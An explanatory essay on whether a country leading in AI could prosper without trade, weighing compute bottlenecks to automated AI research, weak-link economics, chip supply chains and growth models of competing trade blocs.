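Communication also takes more effort as a group grows. Ten colleagues form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and a million form about 500 billion. AI copies, like employees, don't all need to talk to each other, but somebody has to decide which results go to whom. So Becker and Murphy's coordination costs would be lower for AI researchers but wouldn't disappear. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when AI replaces humans, after which progress may depend on how quickly parallelization technology improves.

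### The compute that experiments use

Even perfectly coordinated AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tom Davidson examines this limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity formula

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute, *L* is the thinking that AI researchers supply, and *α* is the weight of compute. The parameter *ρ* measures how easily one input replaces the other, and equals 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the elasticity of substitution. If *ρ* is negative, the inputs are complements. When *α* is 0.5 and *ρ* is −1, the formula is the same as the earlier one for thinking and physical work.

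When *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, which leaves a ceiling of

*Y* = *K* × *α*^(1/*ρ*).

Davidson's main example sets *K* to 1, *α* to 0.5 and *ρ* to −0.2. The ceiling is then 0.5^(−5), or 32. Unlimited AI researchers, however intelligent, would make software improve about 30 times as fast as today and no faster. Other values of *ρ* give very different results:

| *ρ* | Pace with 100 times as much AI thinking | Pace with a million times as much | Ceiling |
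|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |

Davidson had heard that estimates for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would soon end.

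Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. Most of the data come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while AI might multiply research labour by many thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones suggested that this is because businesses need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs, and Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might invent them in days or weeks.

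The estimates also leave out the effect of having better workers rather than more of them. In a survey by other forecasters, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if a company's researchers were all as good as its best employee instead of its median one. If that guess is right, better human researchers with the same chips would already exceed the ceiling of 5.7 that a *ρ* of −0.4 implies. Davidson thinks any ceiling below 10 is implausible, but he bases this on conversations with researchers and on his own list of what they could do with unlimited help, such as designing better experiments and stopping failed ones early.

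Davidson also thinks the formula holds the wrong thing fixed. Research needs experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them, because the largest models grow too. He answers that such experiments have become much scarcer over the past decade, yet progress has not slowed.

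He concluded that *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and 0, so limited compute would hardly slow an explosion at first but could well slow it later. In what he called a rough research note, he estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Much of the dispute depends on the size of the experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate is 2.58, which makes *ρ* about 0.6 and removes the ceiling.

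If only experiments near the size of the largest models count, however, the same data give an elasticity of about zero. Compute became cheaper, but the models grew so much that each such experiment cost more. Research would then need compute and researchers in fixed proportions, and extra AI researchers would add nothing without more compute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a press report's figure for OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warned that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

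The history of AI methods better supports the sceptics. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that three improvements that work at any scale made a small language model about 3.5 times as efficient. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought gains of 10 to 50 times, but only with a lot of compute. In reply to Davidson, Josephson says that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of the best chips, far more than most researchers have. Laboratories with many chips can therefore find promising methods without constantly running experiments at full size.

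Josephson's example of DeepSeek is relevant to a leader that loses access to chips. Export controls limited the Chinese company's supply, yet it trained V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, to train Llama 3.1. But DeepSeek's most helpful methods work best at large scale. Josephson's own tests used a model with 165 million parameters and left out the training that follows a model's main run, where experiments are often smaller.

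Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern with even smaller models. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the compute that an older design needed to reach an easy target, and about 1/29 to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2023, the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data accounted for 88 percent of the gains they could explain, measured in doublings.

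Their method gives Davidson some support, because models with fewer than 30 million parameters were enough to reveal an advantage that grows with scale. But they already knew which design to test, and a laboratory looking for the next transformer wouldn't. Small models can also give wrong results. Researchers published an earlier version of the balancing rule in 2020 that was wrong, partly because they had worked it out on models that were too small.

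### What the rest of the world could supply

What a leader would need from other countries depends on which limit it met. If its AI researchers ran out of different ideas, foreign researchers would be worth more to it than extra copies. In the example with 100 ideas, even a tiny foreign laboratory would double the number tested if it thought of a different 20. The gain would be smaller if the laboratory used the leader's models to come up with ideas. A leader in autarky could still read what foreigners published, and it could train several different models, though it would have to pay for training each one.

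If compute for experiments were the limit, the leader would need more chips. The ceiling in the formula is proportional to *K*, so if *ρ* is −0.2 and the world could go at most 32 times as fast as today, a leader with a quarter of the world's compute could go at most 8 times as fast. Foreign chips would help if the leader could buy or rent them, which depends on the factories that make them. They would also help if foreigners published their experiments, including the failures, because the leader would not have to repeat them.

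If AI research were limited by steps that have to happen in sequence, the rest of the world would add much less. Suppose only a million AI researchers could do useful work on AI at once. A leader with 5 million would gain nothing from another 15 million abroad unless they thought differently. It could move its 4 million spare researchers to medicine or materials, where more of them might be able to work at once. This limit would weaken the claim that a leader needs the world's scale, because a rival with three times as many researchers would have to wait just as long for training runs.

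### Evidence that would tell the limits apart

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and measuring how much progress each group makes. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that many people have tried to train more efficiently. Researchers could see at what size extra agents start to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The fixed time matters because new ideas would become harder to find over a longer project, which is a separate cause of diminishing returns.

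A few variations on the experiment would help show what limits progress. If a group drawn from several different models beat an equally large group of copies, the similarity of the copies would be part of the problem. If doubling the chips for experiments helped more than doubling the agents, compute would be the tighter limit. If neither made much difference, the remaining delay would probably come from steps that must be done in sequence. NanoGPT is small, however, so the experiment couldn't show whether methods that work on it also work on the largest models.

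In the paper behind his report, Trammell also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If each improvement works without the others, separate teams could have found them all at the same time. If many help only when combined with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

AI companies hold the other evidence. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending among staff, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Studies that build on Whitfill and Wu could then replace the assumed one third with measured values. They could also check whether laboratories that ran many more AI researchers without adding compute for experiments improved their algorithms any faster.

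## Factories, materials and experience held by other countries

However many researchers a leader could run, someone would still have to make what they designed. The earlier formula for combining thinking with physical work shows how adding more thinking changes the value of each. With one unit of both, a little more of either adds the same output. With a hundred units of thinking and still one of physical work, a little more physical work adds almost four times as much as before, and a little more thinking adds almost nothing. If everyone earns what their last unit adds, the share of all income going to owners of the physical inputs rises from half to 99 percent.

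Physical inputs include machines, electricity, minerals and manual labour. An electrician who wires data centres would earn more as AI became more abundant, until a robot could do the wiring. A leading country that supplied only AI might therefore get a small share of the income that its AI made possible. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems that tell workers in German factories how to build better robots. A single American company could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain. If several American companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of it.

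### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that the weakest links limit the whole. They put the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *s*, at 0.3, which means that one task replaces another very poorly. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *c* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed. The constant-elasticity formula then implies that output rises by a factor of

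(1/(1 − *c*))^(*s*/(1 − *s*)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this to work that a person could do remotely at a computer, which they take to be a third of American output. If *c* is 1/3, the factor is 1.5^0.43, or about 1.19, so unlimited free work of this kind would make the country only about 19 percent richer (their draft gives 18). Even if machines became infinitely productive at 95 percent of all tasks, output would rise only 3.6-fold.

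A shortage of an input reduces output far more than a glut raises it. By the same formula, an endless supply of an input that makes up 2 percent of costs would add less than 1 percent to output. Losing half of the input would reduce output by 3 percent, and losing nine tenths of it would reduce output by 51 percent. An isolated leader could face such losses for anything that it bought abroad and couldn't replace. Jones's (2026) slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, list ASML's chip-printing machines as an example of a weak link, beside the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. He adds that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce.

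Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth in an economy where machines gradually take over production and research. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

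These results depend on how fast machines have improved relative to people, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated and when. From this they estimate that in American business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

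Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) finds Jones's case for a slow start persuasive. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects automation sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough. The two sides disagree mainly about how long the bottlenecks will last. A closed economy would have more of them, because it would lack foreign inputs as well as automated ones.

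### Advanced chips

Advanced chips are the clearest case, since AI runs on them. Engineers design the chip, which may have tens of billions of transistors. A factory then prints the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer, one layer at a time. For the finest layers it uses ASML's machines, which fire a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to make extreme ultraviolet light. Light-sensitive chemicals on the wafer record the pattern, and other machines etch it into the wafer and add metal. Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor to stacks of memory chips.

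| Step | Where most of the ability lies | What the United States has |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Nvidia, AMD, Google and most makers of design software |
| Printing machines | Netherlands, with mirrors from Germany | A plant in California that makes the light sources |
| Materials | Japan for wafers and light-sensitive chemicals, China for gallium | Some wafer and chemical plants |
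| Fabrication | Taiwan for processors, South Korea for memory | Intel and TSMC factories in Arizona, and the memory maker Micron |
| Packaging | Taiwan | Plants planned or under construction |

The United States owns a much larger share of the world's AI chips than it makes. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States and 15 percent in China, though its list covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total. Most of those chips came from factories in Taiwan. If trade stopped, American companies would keep the chips they had, but their computing capacity would stop growing and then shrink. The loss would grow each year as old chips wore out and other countries installed newer ones.

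Building the missing steps at home takes years. A chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years, according to figures collected in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and started large-scale production there at the end of 2024. A factory in the United States costs twice as much as one in Taiwan and takes twice as long to build, according to a *Tom's Hardware* article that Sytsma cites. By March 2025 TSMC had promised to spend $165 billion in Arizona.

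A 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association estimated that making every major region self-sufficient in chips would take at least $1 trillion in initial investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. The estimate assumes that each region could copy the existing technology, which is doubtful for the machines that print circuits onto chips. ASML shipped its first extreme ultraviolet prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology in volume only around 2019.

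China's experience gives some idea of how long a determined country would need to build these machines itself. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell them to Chinese companies. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers, some of whom had worked for ASML, had built a prototype that produced the necessary light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. AI engineers might take less time, but they would still have to grind mirrors, test them and wait for the results.

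### Where the other machines are

Chips are a small part of what a leader would have to replace. Davidson, writing for Forethought, estimates in a footnote that the world's productive capital, such as factories, machines, roads and power stations, is worth about $400 trillion. No single country has most of this capital or most of the people who know how to run it. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI arrives to take place outside the United States, even if American companies lead in AI by a wide margin. In his example, German workers already have factories, and using those is faster and cheaper than building new ones in Ohio.

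Davidson expects this pattern to last. If the first robots that can build other robots come out of factories in Germany, Japan and Mexico, the next generation will mostly start there too. American companies might own some of those factories, but they couldn't move them home if trade ended.

China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and refines around nine tenths of the world's rare earths, the metals in the magnets that electric motors and robots need. When China restricted exports of these magnets in 2025, Ford stopped production at a car plant in Chicago for a week, even though the magnets are a tiny part of a car's cost, like the 2 percent input in the earlier example. But rare earth ores are fairly common, and countries could refine more of them at home within a few years if they accepted the cost and pollution.

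### Experience as a form of scale

A country that received the machines and drawings would still lack practice in using them. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this learning by doing and have found similar patterns for many goods, including solar panels. Unlike the gains from spreading a fixed cost, it depends on how many units a producer has ever made, not how many it makes this year.

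If a leader's home industry has made a quarter as many units as its foreign competitors, it is two doublings behind, and at Wright's rate its units cost 56 percent more. A firm building its first printing machine would be eight doublings behind a rival that had built 256, and its machine would cost about six times as much. The newcomer could close much of the gap quickly, since its second machine is already a doubling and it can learn from others' mistakes. A fast-growing economy would also learn fast, because total output would double every few years or even every year.

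AI systems also improve with use, because the companies that run them see where they fail and can train the next version on the results. Cunningham and colleagues count data, along with labour and compute, among the inputs that could hold back AI progress. Foreign customers therefore give an AI leader experience as well as money, and a leader that banned exports would lose that experience. An American company that had mostly trained its robots in American warehouses, for instance, would benefit from experience on a German factory floor.

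Because AI systems can copy skills from one another, a leading AI economy could in principle bring home much of what its systems learned abroad before trade ended. It would learn nothing this way from companies that kept its systems out of their factories, as ASML has good reason to do.

### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma's model for RAND combines this kind of learning with technology and hardware, and is used to work out when a leading bloc's temporary lead over a following bloc becomes permanent. The technology gap, *x*, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI, and the hardware gap, *h*, measures how much more equipment it has to run AI on. All three are logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader is at twice the follower's level.

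When hardware is plentiful and the head start has ended, the gaps change each year by

Δ*x* = *ux* + *bz* and Δ*z* = *qx* + *vz*.

The numbers *u* and *v* are normally negative, because the follower copies the leader and catches up. The number *b* measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and *q* measures how much better AI encourages wider use. Suppose *u* and *v* are both −0.2, so that each lead would shrink by 20 percent a year by itself. Two equal leads then shrink by 10 percent a year if *b* and *q* are 0.1, but grow by 10 percent a year if *b* and *q* are 0.3. In general, the lead sustains itself if *bq* is greater than *uv*, or if *u* is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up its own improvement.

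A lack of hardware can interrupt this process. When *z* exceeds *h*, the leader can't run all the AI it wants to, and it learns only from the AI it runs. But the leader's higher income pays for more hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn more. A shortage of chips may then protect the leader, because the poorer follower can't afford enough hardware to catch up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The leader began with an advantage that lasted 3 to 24 months and then faded. The gap eventually closed in 20 to 24 percent of simulations, depending on the case. The table shows the share in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

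| Length of the head start | Investment responds fast | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew *u* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI sped up its own improvement by assumption in about 63 percent of the simulations. Those simulations produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. Sytsma let *b* and *q* range from 0 to 1 because no evidence exists to narrow them. The more informative result is that 82 simulations reached a 100-fold gap without self-accelerating AI, nearly all because the leader kept turning its income into hardware.

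Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich, for instance by restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains. The strongest response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-accelerating AI, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. So countries that hold essential factories would have real power over a leader that depended on accumulating hardware, but much less over one whose software was improving itself.

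But the model can't show how much a leader needs those factories. Each bloc makes a single kind of good, so it is never short of one particular machine. Hardware is a single quantity that rises with income, regardless of who makes the lenses. The blocs don't explicitly trade goods, and copying enters only through the rates at which gaps close. The model also assumes that AI replaces human labour perfectly, which removes the weak links that Jones and Tonetti emphasise. An appendix relaxes this last assumption, and a lasting lead remains possible.

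### How quickly machines could rebuild the missing inputs

Under full automation, a leader's machines could build more machines without needing more workers. Forethought estimated that physical capital would at first take about a year to double after AGI arrived, and might eventually double in weeks. Davidson later added that a faster start was more plausible than he had first assumed, because AI might by then have improved well beyond human level.

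A leader with a quarter of the world's capital would have $100 trillion, against $300 trillion elsewhere. If its stock doubled every year and the others' stayed the same, it would overtake their combined stock in about 19 months. If the others' stock doubled every two years, overtaking them would take a little over three years. A company that started with $1 trillion would need more than eight years of annual doublings to reach $400 trillion. To reach that total in nine months, it would have to double its capital every month.

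Doubling the capital stock every year would be very fast by today's standards. The world produces about $100 trillion a year with its $400 trillion of capital, so if people consumed nothing and no machine wore out, the stock would grow 25 percent a year and double in about three years. To double every year, each machine would have to produce four times as much. Robots might achieve this in a factory that now runs 40 hours a week by running it for all 168, but they would gain far less in chip factories, which already run day and night.

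The number of factories could double quickly even if each took a long time to build. If machines needed three years to build new factories but built eight times as many as already existed, the number would still double every year on average. A leader cut off from trade would find the first round hardest, because it would have to make the machines it lacked before it could multiply them.

Suppose a leader couldn't make one essential input, again worth 2 percent of costs, and had only a fixed supply of it while all its other inputs doubled every year. After five years the other inputs would have grown 32-fold, but with *s* at 0.3, output would have grown only 5.3-fold and almost stopped rising. If the leader then learned to make the input, output could catch up quickly, because the other factories would already be built. Stockpiling the input before the break would shorten the delay, as would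 buying foreign printing machines and spare parts while they were still for sale.

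## The arguments for and against self-sufficiency, premise by premise

Someone who believes that an AI leader could do without the rest of the world has to defend five separate claims:

1. A country can make researchers out of compute.
2. Enough of these AI researchers can do useful work at the same time.
3. Investment at home can replace sales to foreign customers.
4. The country can learn to make the machines and materials it used to import.
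5. The cost of leaving world trade doesn't last long.

Someone who disagrees can grant all five and still object, on the strength of three others:

1. Because of increasing returns to scale, larger economies grow faster.
2. Countries that trade and share ideas grow as if they were one large economy.
3. The rest of the world is larger than the leader and would go on trading without it.

If the first five claims are true, a self-sufficient economy could grow fast. If the other three are true, the countries that kept trading would grow faster. Both conclusions can hold at once, as in the toy model where a leader's growth speeds up every year while its share of world output falls from 25 to 10 percent. A government that only wanted its people to be rich could accept that outcome, but one that wanted most of the world's output could not.

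### What a closed economy would have to supply

The claim that AI could replace foreign scientists has a good deal of support, since a single company's chips might run millions of AI researchers once AI matches human experts. It fails wherever people still have to do part of the work, because the leader would then be worse off without foreign scientists. Even if the claim holds completely, it shows only that the leader could grow fast without them. Other countries can run AI researchers on their own compute too, so if AI multiplies everyone's research effort by ten, a leader that had a quarter of the world's effort still has a quarter.

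Nobody has tested whether millions of AI researchers could all find useful work. If copies of one model kept having the same ideas, or had to wait for long training runs, a leader would invent more slowly than one would expect from its stock of chips, but so would a larger bloc. Evidence that they could not all find useful work would therefore weaken the case for fast growth under self-sufficiency but strengthen the case that a smaller leader could keep up with a larger bloc.

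Investment at home can replace the total spending of foreign customers, though it works less well for inventions whose buyers are few or poor. It can't stop those customers from paying the leader's rivals instead. Suppose the leader and a rival bloc each spend $100 billion a year on AI research, and $10 billion of the leader's budget comes from customers in the rival bloc. If those customers switch to the rival's AI, the leader has $90 billion and the rival $110 billion, or 22 percent more. The leader's government could replace the missing $10 billion with tax money, which would be enough for fast growth, but the rival would keep its extra $10 billion.

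Researchers and investment both depend on the leader's ability to make what it used to import, above all chips. French cotton spinners learned to replace an import under the protection of Napoleon's blockade, but China's engineers had not replaced ASML's chip-printing machine by the end of 2025. Robots might mine poorer ore deposits or recycle more scrap, but they can't create copper deposits in a country that has none.

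Replacing imports matters for both meanings of "need". A leader that can't replace an essential input will stop growing when its stockpile runs out. A leader that can replace it only slowly may eventually grow fast, but its rivals will be ahead by then.

### Why Davidson counts blocs and not countries

Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought begins with an argument that favours the leader. Once machines can do both thinking and physical work, an economy can reinvest its output in more AI workers, which produce more output to reinvest. Davidson expects growth to speed up as a result. He then imagines two countries on the same accelerating path, one of them 50 percent larger than the other. At today's growth of about 3 percent a year, the larger country is 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as growth speeds up, so when output doubles every two years, its lead amounts to seven doublings and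 it produces 128 times as much as the smaller country.

In this calculation, each country grows only from its own resources. But if the United States and Britain trade extensively, American machines help British factories grow and British machines help American ones, so both countries' growth depends on the size of their combined economy. Davidson concludes that larger trading blocs grow faster, whatever the size of the countries in them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading while all other countries traded with each other, it would be the smaller of two blocs and would fall behind.

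Once the leader produces more than half of the world's output, it could refuse to trade with anyone and still outgrow all the other countries combined. It would also be in a strong position to trade, because it could turn down any deal that would make it lose the lead. Below half, it has little bargaining power, because its share would shrink without a deal. Davidson therefore doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could trade its way to a majority, and points out that the United States hasn't done so in the past 100 years. He thinks the natural deal would leave everyone's share unchanged.

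Other ways of dividing the gains would give different results. Suppose the leader produces 25, the others produce 75, and trade adds 10 to each side's output. The leader's share rises from 25 to 29 percent. If the leader instead produced 60 and the others 40, the same gains would lower its share from 60 to 58 percent. Equal gains move the leader's share towards half of world output but never past it.

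Davidson sees two ways a country could reach a majority of world output. The first is a lead in AI. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent to 8 percent. If AI did as much for the United States, the ratio of American output to everyone else's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving it a little over 70 percent of world output. A similar rise would give China two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and Britain traded with much of the world throughout. It is better evidence that a technological leader can gain a large share than that it can do so behind closed borders.

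The other way is an alliance. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent of world output, a thin majority that would fall to 46.5 percent if Japan left. South Korea and Taiwan, which aren't on his list, would add a few points, and their chip factories make them more important than their size suggests. Such an alliance would also need far fewer new factories than the United States alone, since it would include ASML and its suppliers.

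The claim that larger economies grow faster is open to dispute. Kremer's population figures for the distant past fit it, but in the twentieth century the number of researchers multiplied without a comparable rise in growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much. If growth never accelerates, a leader that leaves world trade would suffer a loss and then grow about as fast as everyone else, so its share of world output would drop but not keep falling. The argument against isolation would then concern the level of the leader's output rather than its growth rate, and the majority condition would matter much less.

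Davidson raises two further difficulties for a leader that gains a majority. First, its allies may fear being excluded later. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to join. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country wouldn't face the problem because its government could stop part of it from breaking away. Second, technology may eventually reach its limits, at which point the leader would stop growing and the others would catch up. To keep its lead, it would have to take resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources.

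Outgrowing the others might also give a country less power over them than it seems. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a country with such an economic lead would probably find a way to neutralize those weapons at some point, though he called this more speculative.

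Davidson described his whole essay as tentative. He was least sure how quickly other countries would copy the leader's technology, and the historical evidence is mixed. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about 1/25 today.

### How long a threefold loss would last

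Davidson accepted that no country can make everything it needs, and asked how much a country would lose if trade suddenly ended. He supposed that the United States had come to produce more than half of world output, and that the end of trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Everyone would be poorer, but the American share would be the same, so the United States would still be on course to outgrow the others. He thought that if the economy was by then doubling every year or even every week, a country might consider the loss small compared with lasting dominance.

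A worked example shows what the threefold loss involves. The arithmetic is the author's, not Davidson's. Suppose a country's output falls from 100 to 33 and then doubles every year. It produces 67 after one year and 133 after two, and it regains its old level after log₂ 3 = 1.58 years, or about 19 months. The result depends almost entirely on the growth rate:

| Growth after the break | Time to regain the old level |
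|---|---|
| 100% a year | 19 months |
| 30% a year | 4.2 years |
| 6% a year | 19 years |
| 2% a year | 55 years |

The third row is close to what one growth model predicts. In RAND's simulations for 2025 to 2045, an economy that lets AI agents act on their own grows on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that uses AI only as a tool. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, it would be about 6 percent. A government that expected effects of that size would be giving up most of a generation's progress, so the claim that the loss is brief holds only if growth becomes extremely fast.

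Even at the fastest rate in the table, the country doesn't catch up with what it would have produced with trade. After 19 months it produces 100 instead of 300. The loss is a level effect because the country stays 19 months behind its old path for as long as output doubles every year, unless it recovers the lost productivity by learning to make what it used to import.

The example also assumes that growth resumes at full speed the day after the break. In the worst case, an economy that needed a new chip factory would not grow at all during the 2.5 to 6.5 years it takes to build one. Rivals that doubled their output every year in the meantime would grow to between 6 and 90 times their original size.

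We also can't tell from fast growth alone whether the leader outgrows the others, because that depends on how much the others lose. Suppose the leader produces 60 and everyone else 40. If both sides fall to a third, the leader has 20 against 13 and keeps its 60 percent share. If only the leader loses, it has 20 against 40, and its share falls to 33 percent. To keep a majority in that case, it would need to start with more than 75 percent of world output.

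Which case is closer to the truth depends on what each side supplies. Smith's argument about the extent of the market suggests that the smaller side loses more. In the formula for specialized inputs, with *s* = 4 and no trade barriers before the break, a bloc that keeps 60 percent of its old market loses 16 percent of its output per worker, and one that keeps 40 percent loses 26 percent. The larger bloc's share of world output would then rise from 60 to 63 percent. But the formula treats all inputs alike. If the smaller side had ASML and the Taiwanese chip factories, it might lose less than the leader, although it would also lose access to the leader's AI, which could be just as hard to replace.

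Davidson thought a sudden break unlikely, because the leader could instead threaten one to negotiate a deal that spared everyone the loss and still let it pull ahead, or it could withdraw from trade gradually. Suppose the country in the example spreads its threefold loss over four years. Its output would then grow 5.3-fold over that time, or about 52 percent a year, instead of 16-fold. The country ends up in the same place as after a sudden break, but its voters would see slower growth instead of a slump. It would also have four years to build the missing factories while it could still buy foreign machines for them, though its rivals would have the same four years to prepare.

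### A head start against a larger bloc

Kokotajlo replied that Davidson was putting too much weight on size. He thought a country with a lead of several years in automated AI research could outgrow the rest of the world even if it was small, and that a lead of a few months might be enough. He assumed that nobody attacked the leader or cut it off from trade.

Under that second assumption, Kokotajlo's leader becomes self-sufficient by trading first, so he wasn't describing autarky. At first the leader trades as much as it can. It sells drugs, games, software and other products that it can invent cheaply, and spends the money on raw materials and labour. With these it builds robots and factories that can build more of themselves. Once it has enough of them, it no longer needs foreign goods and has little use for money. He thought even an early embargo might fail, depending on how large an industrial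 base a robot economy needs to get started, which nobody knows.

A second worked example, again the author's arithmetic, shows how large a head start in AI research must be to outweigh size. Suppose the leader holds a quarter of the world's compute, its rivals pool the other three quarters, and AI does all the research on both sides. Jones's equation for AI research gives the growth rate of algorithm quality as

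Δ*A*/*A* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* + *φ* − 1).

The rivals have three times as much compute, *C*. To improve its algorithms at the same rate, the leader needs algorithms that are better by a factor *L*, where

*L*^(*λ* + *φ* − 1) = 3^*λ*.

Because *r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*), the exponent on the left equals *λ*(*r* − 1)/*r*. Solving for *L* gives

*L* = 3^(*r*/(*r* − 1)).

The last column of the table converts each lead into time, using Forethought's estimate that software efficiency has been doubling about every six months.

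| Returns to research (*r*) | Lead in algorithm quality needed | Head start at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2-fold | 1.2 years |
| 2 | 9-fold | 1.6 years |
| 1.5 | 27-fold | 2.4 years |
| 1.2 | 729-fold | 4.8 years |
| 1 or less | No lead is enough | None |

When *r* is above 1, a leader with more than the required lead pulls further ahead every month, while one with less loses ground until its rivals pass it. If *r* is 1 or less, the rivals overtake the leader whatever its head start. At *r* = 0.5, for example, the quality of the leader's algorithms eventually settles at a third of its rivals'.

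The estimates of *r* don't settle which row applies. Davidson and Houlden's median was 1.2, which would require a 729-fold lead. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 runs from values at which no lead would be enough to values at which a lead of less than fivefold would be. When *r* is near 1, a small change in it greatly changes the lead required. Nobody can say from present evidence whether a head start of a given length would be enough.

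The value of a head start also depends on the pace of progress. At the recent pace, a six-month lead is only a twofold lead, which falls short in every row of the table. Kokotajlo had in mind the much faster pace of *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote in which AI takes over AI research. Davidson estimated that in such an intelligence explosion, six months of progress would be equivalent to about a millionfold increase in effective compute. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times as fast and are much cleverer. A millionfold lead in algorithms would be enough in every row where a lead can be enough.

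A lead might not be large enough against a much larger rival. Kokotajlo offered Israel as an example of a small leader, with 5 percent of the world's compute against more than ten times as much in the United States. He then withdrew the example because he thought the Americans would catch up quickly with so much more compute. The formula supports this. Against ten times the compute, the leader needs a 100-fold lead if *r* is 2 and a millionfold lead if *r* is 1.2, so at the median estimate even a six-month lead during an explosion would only just be enough.

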